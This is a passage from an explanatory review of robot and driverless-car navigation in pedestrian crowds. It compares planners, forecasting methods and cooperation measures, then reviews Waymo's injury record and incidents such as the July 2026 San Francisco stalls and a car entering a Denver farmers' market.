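| Joint model | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| SARL | 17% | 37% | 25% |
| Dynamic window approach | 24% | 35% | 32% |

The joint model came closest to human performance on every measure. Of the other two, SARL did better than the dynamic window approach with a cut-off of 0.21 metres but slightly worse with one of 0.3. Neither distance would be safe for a physical robot. A robot 40 centimetres wide and a person 50 centimetres wide touch when their centres are about 45 centimetres apart, so many runs counted as safe could have ended in contact.

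The recorded people could not react to the planner, so every planner looks more dangerous than it would be among attentive pedestrians. The replay also favours planners that choose the same path as the person they replaced. A planner that went left where the person had gone right might have worked just as well in reality, but in the replay nobody would have made room on the left.

Trautman and Patel therefore suggest using replays to rule planners out. They argue that a planner that fails in a replay will most likely fail in a real crowd, although success in a replay doesn't show that it will work in one. That may be too strong, because a planner that fails among people who never react might manage well enough among people who do, especially if it moves slowly. A better reason to take such failures seriously, given in *HiCrowd*, is that pedestrians may overlook a small robot and react too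 late. A replay also tests whether a robot can get through without making anybody change course.

Replays probably underestimate how often people would avoid a car, but they are still a fair test of what happens when a pedestrian is looking the other way.

A learned planner's failures depend on the crowd it trained in as well as the crowd it meets. In the same study, Trautman and Patel trained SARL in five simulated environments and tested each version on the Zurich recording. The version trained in a corridor with 0.5 people per square metre took a path more than 25% longer than the real pedestrian's in 71% of runs, and its worst path was nearly 24 times as long. The version trained in the same corridor with 0.16 people per square metre came within 0.21 metres of somebody in 21% of runs. Depending on its training, the planner could therefore freeze or force its way through at the same test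 density. The version in the table, which performed best, had trained among five people in a circle with a radius of 4 metres, or about 0.1 people per square metre.

### Field trials since 2022

Most robots in these studies are small, but a trial in Lausanne used one large enough to carry a person. *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (Paez-Granados, He and colleagues, 2022) reports about 110 trips through street markets on a powered vehicle that supports its rider standing up. Nobody had recruited or instructed the shoppers. The trips were part of CrowdBot, a European research project.

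The vehicle used reactive controllers that continuously adjusted its path or speed and allowed light contact with pedestrians. If the front bumper touched somebody, the software could limit the force and let the vehicle slide past. A vehicle that can make contact is less likely to freeze, but this solution works only for slow, padded vehicles, not for cars at a crossing.

A study at a farmers' market compared two fully autonomous controllers with shared control, in which the rider chose the direction and the software helped avoid collisions. Crowd density averaged about 0.12 people per square metre, with peaks of around 0.5. The vehicle touched a person or something a person was carrying in 4 of 36 autonomous trips and 3 of 16 trips with shared control. In five of the seven cases, the rider or a supervisor pressed the emergency stop. The other two were light touches against a shopping trolley,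 which its owner didn't notice. The likely causes included pedestrians who sped up faster than the vehicle could, the vehicle's inability to move sideways, and people the sensors missed because they were standing next to an obstacle.

Paez-Granados and colleagues then grouped 48 trips, including some from a busier Christmas market, by crowd density. All the trips used shared control, so the results show how the vehicle and its rider performed together.

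| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 15 | 20 | 13 |
| Average people per m² within 2.5 m | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Average people per m² within 5 m | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Peak people per m² within 2.5 m | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Average closest approach | 1.44 m | 0.96 m | 0.85 m |
| Time on an empty route as a share of time in the crowd | 33% | 30% | 20% |

The vehicle kept moving in the densest crowds but took about five times as long as on an empty route, compared with three times in the lightest crowds. The reported 10% drop from medium to high density is a drop of ten percentage points, and it meant that trips took about 50% longer.

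The vehicle touched people in three of the 20 medium-density trips and in none of the 13 high-density ones. This might be luck. At the medium-density contact rate, the chance of no contact in 13 trips would be about 12%. But Paez-Granados and colleagues also found streams of people easier to handle than the mixed traffic at the farmers' market, where people came from six streets and some stood still. In a stream, most people move similarly, and the vehicle can slow down and move with them.

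These trips don't contradict the cafeteria result that a reactive planner stalled above a density of 0.55. That figure is an average, and the average densities in Lausanne were less than half as high, although the peaks were higher. The Lausanne vehicle could also steer. It made other mistakes that a density figure doesn't capture, such as driving into shops and into the middle of queues.

Two newer systems directly use the way people move in streams. *Following Is All You Need* (2025) describes a robot that picks someone going its way and follows them. In one run along a busy 150-metre campus corridor, it met more than 40 people and travelled at up to 1 metre per second without a collision. When the person in front slowed down, the robot switched to someone else. The crowd may have been sparse. If the corridor was 3 metres wide, 40 people spread along it would be about 0.09 per square metre.

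*HiCrowd* uses a learned policy to choose a group to follow and a receding-horizon planner to avoid collisions on the way. The tests used recordings averaging about 7 people in the scene and simulated opposing streams averaging about 20. Other planners tended to get stuck in dense oncoming streams, while HiCrowd froze less. It also moved through dense streams of visitors at the museum and at Expo 2025 without further training.

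Following people is a sensible way to travel along a crowded corridor, and it may help a delivery robot on a pavement. It is little help to a car turning across a pedestrian crossing, because nobody there is walking in the car's direction.

### Is there a general threshold?

The results do not show a density at which navigation generally fails. The table lists them from lowest to highest density and includes the 2026 simulations by Zhang and colleagues, in which a robot crossed a small, very crowded arena.

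| Study and setting | People per m² | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoPlan*, simulated factory | Above 0.016, whole floor | Task planner with a reactive local planner | Collisions begin |
| *Following Is All You Need*, campus corridor | Perhaps 0.09 | Following people | No collision in one run |
| Paez-Granados and colleagues, farmers' market | 0.12, average near the vehicle | Reactive, tolerates contact | Contact in 4 of 36 trips |
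| Trautman and Patel, replayed crowd | 0.2, within 3 m | Dynamic window approach | Came within 0.21 m in 24% of runs |
| Trautman and Patel, replayed crowd | 0.2, within 3 m | Joint model | Came within 0.21 m in 5% of runs |
| Paez-Granados and colleagues, both markets | 0.26, average within 2.5 m | Shared control | No contact in 13 trips, but very slow |
| Trautman and colleagues, cafeteria | From 0.3, average over the run | Predict-then-plan | Unsafe in more than half of runs |
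| Trautman and colleagues, cafeteria | Above 0.55, average over the run | Reactive, forward only | No progress |
| Trautman and colleagues, cafeteria | Above 0.8, average over the run | Joint model, several destinations | Unsafe in all 5 runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated arena | 2.33, whole arena | Learned planner | Failed in 14% of runs |

One simulated robot on a factory floor began to hit people at 0.016 people per square metre, while another in an arena got through 86% of the time at nearly 150 times that density. This difference doesn't measure how much better the second planner is, because the factory figure is an average that hides the local clusters where the collisions probably happened, and the simulated people in the arena followed a fixed set of rules.

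Some of the spread comes from how researchers measure density. In the busiest Lausanne trips, the average was 0.19 people per square metre within 5 metres of the vehicle and 0.26 within 2.5 metres, and the peak was 0.78. The same trips could therefore support a "safe" density of either 0.2 or 0.8. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report peak local densities, which reached 1 person per square metre in their test with five pedestrians but stayed below 0.75 in their test with ten. Zhang and colleagues write that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities, or don't test the robot in crowds denser than those used in development.

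Researchers also define failure differently. A failure is an emergency stop in the cafeteria figures, a close pass in the replays, and physical contact in the Lausanne figures. Definitions of freezing vary too. *HiCrowd* measures the share of time the robot spends at zero speed, whereas Sathyamoorthy and colleagues counted a robot as frozen only if it was stuck for more than 10 seconds. A planner that often pauses for a second would do badly on the first measure but never count as frozen on the second.

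Even with perfect measurements, density leaves out how people are moving and how much room the vehicle takes up. Suppose everyone walks at speed v across the path of a stationary vehicle. The number of people per second who have to go around it is roughly

density × v × (length of the vehicle's side + width of a person)

When people walk at 1.3 metres per second in a crowd of 0.3 people per square metre, a robot 40 centimetres long gets in the way of about one person every three seconds, while a car 4.5 metres long gets in the way of two people every second. If the same people are standing in a queue, nobody has to go around either vehicle, but a queue across the car's path can still block it.

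Failures also increase gradually, so any threshold depends on how many failures are acceptable. The best cafeteria planner was unsafe in 7% of runs at densities a little below 0.3, 21% at about 0.3 and 44% as density approached 0.8. Its limit would be near 0.8 if failure in half of runs were acceptable, but below 0.3 if only one failure in ten runs were. The simulated factory robot's performance also worsened gradually, though its collisions didn't rise steadily with the number of people because they also depended on the routes people took.

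Trautman and Patel instead conclude from the cafeteria data that planning separately from prediction reduces safety at every density. The data mostly support them, since the predict-then-plan method did worse than the best joint model from just below 0.3 up to about 0.8. However, neither method had an unsafe run in the lowest density band, and both nearly always failed in the two highest. The choice of method mattered most at the densities in the middle, which on the reported scale include many busy streets.

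None of these trials is large enough to set a crowd-density limit for cars. In the lowest density band of the cafeteria trial, the three planners that could make unsafe runs made none in 59 attempts. Their true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, or one emergency stop in every 20 crossings.

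## Whether better prediction helps, and whether people cooperate with robots

The cafeteria trials compared planners that differed in several ways at once, so they cannot show how much of the trouble came from poor forecasts and how much from ignoring people's reactions to the robot. A cleaner test keeps the planner the same and changes only the forecast. If the main problem is that people are too hard to predict, the robot should do better with more accurate forecasts. If the main problem is that the forecast leaves out the robot, a joint model of people and the robot should help more, provided that people do make room for robots.

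### One controller, five forecasts

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 80 participants, half at the University of Michigan and half at a laboratory in Toulouse. In each session, two participants and a robot shared a floor 3.5 metres square, which gave a crowd density of about 0.16 people per square metre. The participants built towers from coloured blocks at six small tables while the robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress. The layout made their paths cross repeatedly.

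Each pair did this five times, for about three and a half minutes each time. The robot always used the same receding-horizon planner and never exceeded 0.3 metres per second, but its forecasts changed. The table gives the forecasts' average displacement error over 4.8 seconds.

| Forecast | What it assumes | Error, Michigan | Error, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The robot takes no account of people | – | – |
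| Static | People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | People keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | A neural network trained on recorded pedestrians forecasts people and robot together | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | People and robot share the work of avoiding each other | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Stratton and colleagues found that productivity, measured as goals reached per second and averaged over person and robot, was lower when forecasts were more accurate. Participants walked more smoothly with more accurate forecasts, but their ratings of workload and discomfort had no clear relationship with forecast error.

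The robot that ignored people reached its goals fastest and by the straightest routes. The group also got more done with it than with either joint model. Participants found it more uncomfortable than the robot that used the Human Scene Transformer, but about as uncomfortable as the one that used CoHAN. Some called it more predictable. People can tolerate a robot like this only because it moves at about 1 km/h and they can step around it.

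The study is good evidence that average displacement error is a poor guide to how well a robot will move among people. It is weaker evidence that accurate forecasts don't help, because none of the forecasts was accurate. Even the best was off by an average of 0.93 metres in a room 3.5 metres across. Constant-velocity forecasts over the same length of time were off by only 0.39 metres in the street and campus recordings that Schöller and colleagues used, where people mostly walked straight on instead of stopping at tables and turning back. The constant-velocity forecast had the lowest error at both sites, so the more elaborate models didn't give the planner more accurate forecasts.

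### Why equal errors can lead to different behaviour

Average displacement error measures how far a forecast is from the truth, but not in which direction. Suppose a woman is 2 metres from the robot's route and walking towards it at 1 metre per second. One forecast puts her speed at 0.7 metres per second and another at 1.3. Over 4.8 seconds, both have an average displacement error of about 0.8 metres.

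Suppose a pedestrian will reach the robot's route in 2 seconds. A forecast that underestimates her speed predicts 2.9 seconds, and one that overestimates it predicts 1.5. The smaller of the two robots in the study needs about 2.8 seconds to clear a path half a metre wide. With the slow forecast, the robot sets off and is still in her way when she arrives, while with the fast one it waits and passes behind her.

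Stratton and colleagues looked for this effect by grouping forecasts with nearly equal displacement errors. Within each group, even those with low error, the forecasts varied widely in how well they matched how fast and how directly people walked.

A forecast can also cause trouble by changing too often. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested forecasting networks in a driving simulator and found that one family repeatedly switched between different futures for the same road user. A planner that followed only the most probable future kept changing its plan, so the car drove jerkily. Benchmarks miss this fault because they usually evaluate one forecast per scene, whereas a car makes a new one several times a second.

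### An earlier test with a faster robot

*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) had reported a similar result for a self-balancing robot with a preferred speed of 0.8 metres per second. The robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 metre floor under three conditions. In the cooperative condition, three people walked naturally between the corners. In the aggressive condition, one person walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot. In the distracted condition, one person set off to one side and then quickly turned back.

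The robot used either constant-velocity forecasts or a neural network called Social GAN, which supplied 1 or 20 possible futures. With 20 futures, Social GAN had a lower average displacement error than constant velocity in all three conditions, including 0.26 metres compared with 0.39 in the cooperative condition. But the robot did not keep significantly further from people or reach its goal significantly sooner.

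The forecasts may have improved less than those figures suggest. Poddar and colleagues generally scored the network on whichever of its 20 predictions came closest to the actual path, and random variation among predictions can improve that score. When the network made only one prediction, it was slightly more accurate than a constant-velocity forecast in the cooperative condition and less accurate in the other two. The forecasts also covered only 1.2 seconds, and assuming constant velocity usually works well over so short a time.

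A small improvement in the forecast could not have helped the planner much, because it chose among ten directions, 36 degrees apart, and a forecast that is 13 centimetres better will rarely change which direction is best. Each forecast also had only 10 or 20 trials per condition. Even with 20, a test would probably miss any difference smaller than about nine-tenths of the normal variation between trials. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from this network in this planner, but not a moderate one. Participants did say afterwards that the robot felt safer and more predictable with the network, which clearance and travel time don't measure.

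### Studies in which forecasts helped

Aslam and colleagues found that better prediction helped a real delivery robot. They compared a learned forecast with one that assumed constant velocity, in ten scenes where one to three people walked along set routes.

| People | Closest approach: learned | Closest approach: constant velocity | Trip time: learned | Trip time: constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
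| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.31 m | 14.8 s | 18.8 s |
| 2 | 0.30 m | 0.22 m | 24.8 s | 19.8 s |
| 3 | 0.26 m | 0.19 m | 21.2 s | 18.7 s |

With one person, the robot was quicker and kept further away when it used the learned forecast than when it used the constant-velocity one. In one of those scenes, the constant-velocity forecast made it stop abruptly, while the learned forecast let it slow down gradually and adjust its path. With two or three people, the robot kept more distance with the learned forecast but took longer. Each figure is an average of only three or four runs, so the pattern could easily change in a larger test.

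Simulations give stronger evidence for adding error margins to forecasts. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a learned planner collided in 7.3% of runs when it received forecasts without error margins. Adding the margins to its input reduced this to 5.9%, and penalising the robot in training for entering them reduced it further, to 2.9%. The forecasting method mattered much less. When the full system assumed that people would keep a constant velocity, instead of using a neural network to forecast their movement, it collided in 3.7% of runs. The difference between 3.7% and 2.9% was no larger than the variation between training runs.

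The paired runs by Febbraro and colleagues differed only in whether the planner used a safety margin. In 27 of the 300 pairs, the robot touched the obstacle only in the run without the margin, and in one pair it did so only in the run with the margin. The clear safety benefit came from allowing for forecast error, since the forecasts were no more accurate.

Using forecasts at all can also make a large difference. In the simulated corridor in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, forecasts eliminated collisions, though the robot often ran out of time when the corridor was busy. Margins can slow a robot too, by closing gaps it could have used.

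Bouzidi and colleagues' simulation is the most relevant to cars. They chose 50 scenes from recorded driving in which the car had to interact with someone, including merges and pedestrian crossings. They gave each forecast to two planners. The simple planner used only the most probable future. The contingency planner prepared for several futures with plans that began the same way, so the car could delay choosing between them. The scores combine safety, progress and comfort, and the best possible score is 1.

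| Forecast | Simple planner: collisions | Simple planner: score | Contingency planner: collisions | Contingency planner: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12% | 0.75 | 2% | 0.88 |
| Large neural network | 12% | 0.70 | 8% | 0.82 |
| The same network with 86% fewer parameters | 16% | 0.70 | 2% | 0.85 |
| Simple extrapolation of movement | 18% | 0.70 | 4% | 0.75 |

The simple planner scored the same with a large neural network's forecasts as with simple extrapolation. With the contingency planner, every neural network in the study scored higher than extrapolation, and perfect forecasts scored highest. Better forecasts therefore helped when the planner could use them. But the smaller network did at least as well as the large one, despite being slightly less accurate. Each 2% in the collision columns represents one scene, so the scores are a better guide than the differences in collisions.

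With perfect forecasts, the simple planner still collided in six scenes and the contingency planner in one, so the simple planner's extra collisions came from its design. Everyone else in the simulation repeated their recorded movements, so the test could not show whether they would have made room for the vehicle.

Tests of complete driving systems show a similar gap between accuracy and driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight systems' scores on two benchmarks, only the second of which lets the car's choices change the scene. A combined score from the first benchmark largely predicted the ranking on the second, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone, but only 0.45 for collision avoidance alone. Systems that gained safety by making little progress ranked well on the first benchmark but lost points on the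 second for driving slowly or running out of time.

Overall, the evidence partly supports the claim that prediction is the problem. A planner works better when it has forecasts, accounts for how wrong they may be and prepares for more than one future. Reducing the average forecast error by a further 10 or 20 centimetres has helped less, and less consistently.

### Measuring who gives way

The usual safety metrics do not show who prevented a collision. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, simulated a robot and a person approaching each other head-on. The average clearance was 1.18 metres whether only the robot or only the person gave way. A robot that drives straight at people can therefore have a good safety record if they keep getting out of its way.

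Wenzel and Probst proposed a measure called responsibility to capture the difference. It starts from how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction:

conflict = max(0, 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂))

Here d is the predicted distance between their centres at the closest point, and r₁ and r₂ are their radii. The conflict is 1 if they are heading straight for each other and 0 if they will just miss. At each moment, the software calculates what the conflict would have been if one of them had not changed speed or direction. An agent's responsibility is the total reduction in conflict that its changes caused, divided by the initial conflict.

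Suppose the robot and the person each have a radius of half a metre and are heading straight at each other. The robot turns until they would pass with half a metre between their centres, which halves the conflict. The person then turns enough to remove the rest, so each has a responsibility of 0.5. If the robot had kept its course and the person had done all the avoiding, the robot's responsibility would have been 0 and the person's 1.

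Stratton and colleagues used a version of this measure in which a negative value means that someone's movements made a collision more likely. At both Michigan and Toulouse, people did significantly less than the robot to avoid a collision. The robot averaged 0.032 and the participants −0.041 at Michigan, while at Toulouse the robot averaged 0.183 and the participants 0.024. These values are averages over whole trials, including times when no collision threatened, so they are not percentage shares.

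The figures may overstate how uncooperative the participants were. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) caution in *Responsibility and Engagement* that the measure works best in open spaces, because it assumes that people would otherwise walk at a constant velocity. A participant who turned from one table to the next could receive a negative value simply because the robot was in that direction. Stratton and colleagues excluded the periods when the robot turned towards its next goal but apparently kept the participants' turns, which may have exaggerated the difference.

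How much people do to avoid a collision also depends on how much the robot leaves to them. Probst and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre square with 20 people in it. When the robot ignored everyone, the people's median share of the responsibility for avoiding collisions was about 99%. The robot's own median share was 3% when it avoided people only at the last moment, and 33% when it followed the same social force model as they did. The simulated people were programmed to give way, so the figures don't show how real people behave, but they do show that a low share for people near a cautious robot doesn't prove they would refuse to move for a more assertive one.

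There is also evidence that people cooperate with robots. Probst and colleagues cite field studies in which people often made up for robots' poor navigation in public places and did most of the collision avoidance. In the cafeteria, the joint models did better than the predict-then-plan method, as one would expect if diners sometimes made room. Even in Stratton and colleagues' study, only the participants could avoid collisions in the trials with the robot that ignored people.

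### Equal and unequal cooperation

These findings count against planners that assume people will do half the avoiding. CoHAN relies on equal cooperation, and its forecast error was 0.56 metres higher at Michigan, where participants cooperated less, than at Toulouse. The errors of the other three forecasts differed by only 0.11 to 0.22 metres between the sites. CoHAN also updated its plan only 8 times a second, compared with 50 for the simplest forecasts, but its update rate was the same at both sites, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

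The results don't count against joint models in general. A joint model can predict that one person will step aside and another will keep walking, as interacting Gaussian processes do for flexible and determined pedestrians. Stratton and colleagues see their findings as support for models that allow unequal cooperation, including the one from the cafeteria trials. The Human Scene Transformer, which learned from recordings instead of assuming an equal split, received the most positive comments from participants.

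A joint planner also needs to allow for errors in how it expects people to react. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) alternates between planning the robot's path and simulating how people would respond to it, then sets error margins from those simulations. These margins will be too small if real people give way less often than simulated ones. *SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025) starts with several learned forecasts and adjusts them while searching for the robot's path, so that the plan and the forecasts remain consistent.

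### Would people treat a car differently?

Stratton and colleagues suggest that participants cooperated more at Toulouse partly because the robot there was bigger. It weighed 227 kilograms and was 67 centimetres wide, while the one at Michigan weighed 24.5 kilograms and was about half as wide. At Michigan, people often reached around the robot to place a block. If size was the reason, people would probably give way to a car even more readily. But the participants also differed in age and perhaps in culture, so the study doesn't show whether size was responsible.

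The robots' low speed weakens the comparison with cars. At 0.3 metres per second, even the larger robot carried less than a five-hundredth of the kinetic energy of a car at 10 km/h. Participants had little reason to fear the robot and could easily walk around it. They might be much more careful near a car, unless they had learned that it always yields. The study shows that designers should not take cooperation for granted, but it is weak evidence of how much people would cooperate with a car.

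### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate the first two explanations, researchers would have to test with real people and vary two things independently: how good the forecast is and how the planner treats people's reactions. They could drive a car-sized vehicle at walking pace across a closed square while volunteers walked between destinations they heard through earpieces. In half of the runs, the planner would receive the destinations too, which would remove much of the uncertainty about where people were going, though its forecasts would still be imperfect. In each half, the planner would sometimes forecast people's movements as if the vehicle were absent and sometimes use a joint model that allowed unequal cooperation.

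The two explanations imply different results. If the main problem is that people are too hard to predict, giving the planner their destinations should prevent most of the freezing, even if it ignores their reactions. If the main problem is ignoring reactions, that planner should still freeze even with the destinations, and the joint model should do better even without them.

The experiment should include at least two crowd densities. By the earlier calculation, a car with perfect forecasts could fit between evenly spaced people at up to about 0.15 people per square metre without anyone moving aside. Knowing people's destinations should therefore help most at about 0.1, while at 0.3 the car would usually need people to make room. The volunteers should not be able to see a safety operator, because people in an earlier experiment deliberately tested one. Whoever judges the runs should not know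 which version of the planner is driving.

Such an experiment would need about 93 runs for each version at each density, or nearly 750 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in freezing from 50% of runs to 30%. Bringing the same volunteers back over several weeks would also show whether they stopped making room once they learned that the vehicle would wait.

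## What driverless taxis on busy streets show

Driverless taxis are a far larger but much less controlled test than any robot experiment. Earlier in 2026, Waymo said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. If they failed among pedestrians as often as the robots in the cafeteria did, the company could not run a taxi service. Their injury record is very good, but it is much less informative about freezing, because a car that stands still in front of a crowd rarely hurts anyone.

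### Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts seven injury crashes with pedestrians over that distance and estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 for the same driving, a reduction of 93%. For cyclists, it counts nine injury crashes against an estimated 65, a reduction of 86%. Allowing only for chance in these small counts, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 84% to 97% for pedestrians and from 74% to 94% for cyclists.

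Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that operators must file with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo raises these figures because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since denser areas have higher crash rates.

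The counts include crashes that the Waymo did nothing to cause. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces a report of a crash of this kind in Miami Beach, outside the five areas compared. A human driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck an already stopped Waymo. But the comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a cyclist swerved around a stalled Waymo and another car hit her, the comparison would not include her injury.

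Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025) reports that the earlier version found reductions of 82% to 92% for pedestrians and cyclists. The advantage has held up while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

### How much depends on the benchmark

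The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on driverless crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

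One of the 64 involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists, too few for a clear result. The pedestrian rate could be anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. The cyclist rate was 19% above the human rate, but the true figure could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three and a half times as high.

The two studies also use very different human crash rates. The table applies several of them to Waymo's latest mileage, and the last column uses those that Teoh and colleagues calculated.

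| Crashes with | Waymo's count | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, without the correction for unreported crashes | Expected, IIHS human rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 63 | 23 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 44 | 14 |

The IIHS rates are probably too low for this purpose, because they cover whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk or cycle, while Waymo's cars spend more of their time in busier districts. The mix of cities and years differs too. The comparison is still useful because a low human crash rate makes it harder for Waymo to look safer. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes are far fewer than the 23 expected even at the IIHS rates, so chance is a poor explanation. Its nine cyclist crashes are closer to the expected 14, and a fleet with that expected number would have nine or fewer about 12% of the time. The evidence that Waymo injures fewer pedestrians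 than human drivers do is therefore strong, but the size of its advantage with cyclists depends heavily on the location adjustment.

That adjustment matters a good deal for questions about crowds. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) lists "traffic and pedestrian density" among the factors that meaningful comparisons should account for. Waymo's current method does this only roughly, because the human mileage data are annual averages and cannot distinguish a street at noon from the same street at 3 a.m., or an ordinary Saturday from a festival.

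Some other objections to the overall record apply less to pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt in them, but that doesn't affect the risk to pedestrians. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. This limits where the results apply, but they do cover busy city streets.

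Critics have also cited citywide figures. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose 2.6% between 2023 and 2025, but its own counts, 2,896 and 2,907, differ by only 0.4%. Citywide totals are also a poor test of Waymo. In the IIHS study, human drivers covered more than 4,000 times as many miles as Waymo in the same areas and years, so even a perfect fleet would hardly have changed the totals.

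Comparing Waymo's cars with professional drivers would be a more demanding test than comparing them with the average motorist, but Waymo says it lacks the public data to do so. Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans attempted this comparison in New York and found Waymo's cars more dangerous than the city's taxis, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026). Waymo had driven few miles there, so the finding is much weaker evidence than the five-city record. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) overstates the uncertainty if its title refers to pedestrian injuries in the cities where Waymo operates, but the title is fair for every other company.

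### Zoox, Cruise and Tesla

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox and 50 for Cruise through 2024, including some with a human supervisor. Without the miles driven, nobody can tell whether those numbers are high or low. Of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes, two involved pedestrians and one involved a cyclist.

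Tesla has driven far too few miles without a driver to show how safe its cars are around pedestrians. ifeng's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) gives its total as 380,000 miles by late July 2026. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.13 pedestrian injury crashes over that distance, so even a record of no such crashes would be almost no evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers.

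### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Driverless cars have long stopped when their software cannot settle on a safe path. Cruise told Fortune that its cars sometimes entered a "fail state" and paused for long periods, and that this was part of their safety design (*Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, 2023). Brown's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* used video recordings of self-driving cars and found that they most often responded to unusual situations by stopping. Some stopped because a traffic cone was slightly out of place or another driver was slow to enter a four-way junction.

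These examples are at least two years old, and recordings of odd behaviour are not a random sample of driving. The examples also show that a car can freeze with no crowd in sight, so a car that stalls near a crowd may have stopped for a reason unrelated to the people around it.

Drivers can rear-end a car that stops needlessly, so frequent freezing might lead to more rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, though the estimate ranges from 65% less often to 3% more often. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the roughly 180 injury crashes, and its cars have their smallest advantage over human drivers in this type of crash, at 48%. The cars may therefore stop more than human drivers do, but not so much that other vehicles hit them unusually often.

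### San Francisco on 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the Independence Day fireworks. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Waymos blocked junctions as people tried to go home, holding some up for more than three hours. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026), citing NBC Bay Area, reports that dozens of the cars stalled in the gridlock. Crews had to tow away several that had run out of battery.

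The best evidence that the crowd itself was a problem is a letter from the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, to California's transport secretary. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the letter, in which Lurie wrote that the cars "struggled to navigate growing volumes of vehicular traffic and pedestrians". He added that by the end of the show they were stuck in traffic lanes and had blocked key streets.

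Lurie's account fits a planning freeze, but it also fits other causes. A car in a traffic jam cannot move however good its planner is. A car with an empty battery cannot move either, though the battery may have run down while the car stood for hours for another reason. Some cars may have been waiting for instructions from remote staff. Only a car's logs could show whether its planner had rejected a usable gap.

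It is also unclear how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Uber, which sells rides in the same city, wrote to officials blaming Waymo for many of the obstructions. But the city's transport agency apologised for that night's traffic and transit problems, and a hundred thousand people leaving at once would have clogged the streets even without driverless cars. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events in the area, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl.

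The cause of an earlier mass stoppage is clearer. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymos halted across San Francisco at junctions where the traffic signals had gone dark. SFist, the local news site that published Barmann's article, reported at the time that the cars had been asking remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. Pedestrians had little to do with the stoppage, which happened because the cars could not cope with dead signals and was made worse by slow remote help.

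### The Denver farmers' market

On 20 September 2026, a Waymo drove into the South Pearl Street Farmers Market in Denver about 20 minutes before it opened. TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026) draws on reports by local outlets, including 9News and Denver7. The market's manager, Nicole Jarman, told Denver7 that workers had moved the barricades to let vendors' vehicles through, and the Waymo followed them in. Workers tried to stop it and clear its path. Jarman said it did not drive recklessly, and nobody was hurt.

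Waymo said that the car was already heading for a destination on the street when the setup began, and that its system recognised the situation and drove out. Both accounts suggest that the car failed to recognise a temporary closure in time. A human driver might also have followed the vendors' vans through the gap, but a worker could have waved that driver back. The workers in Denver had no obvious way to tell the car to leave.

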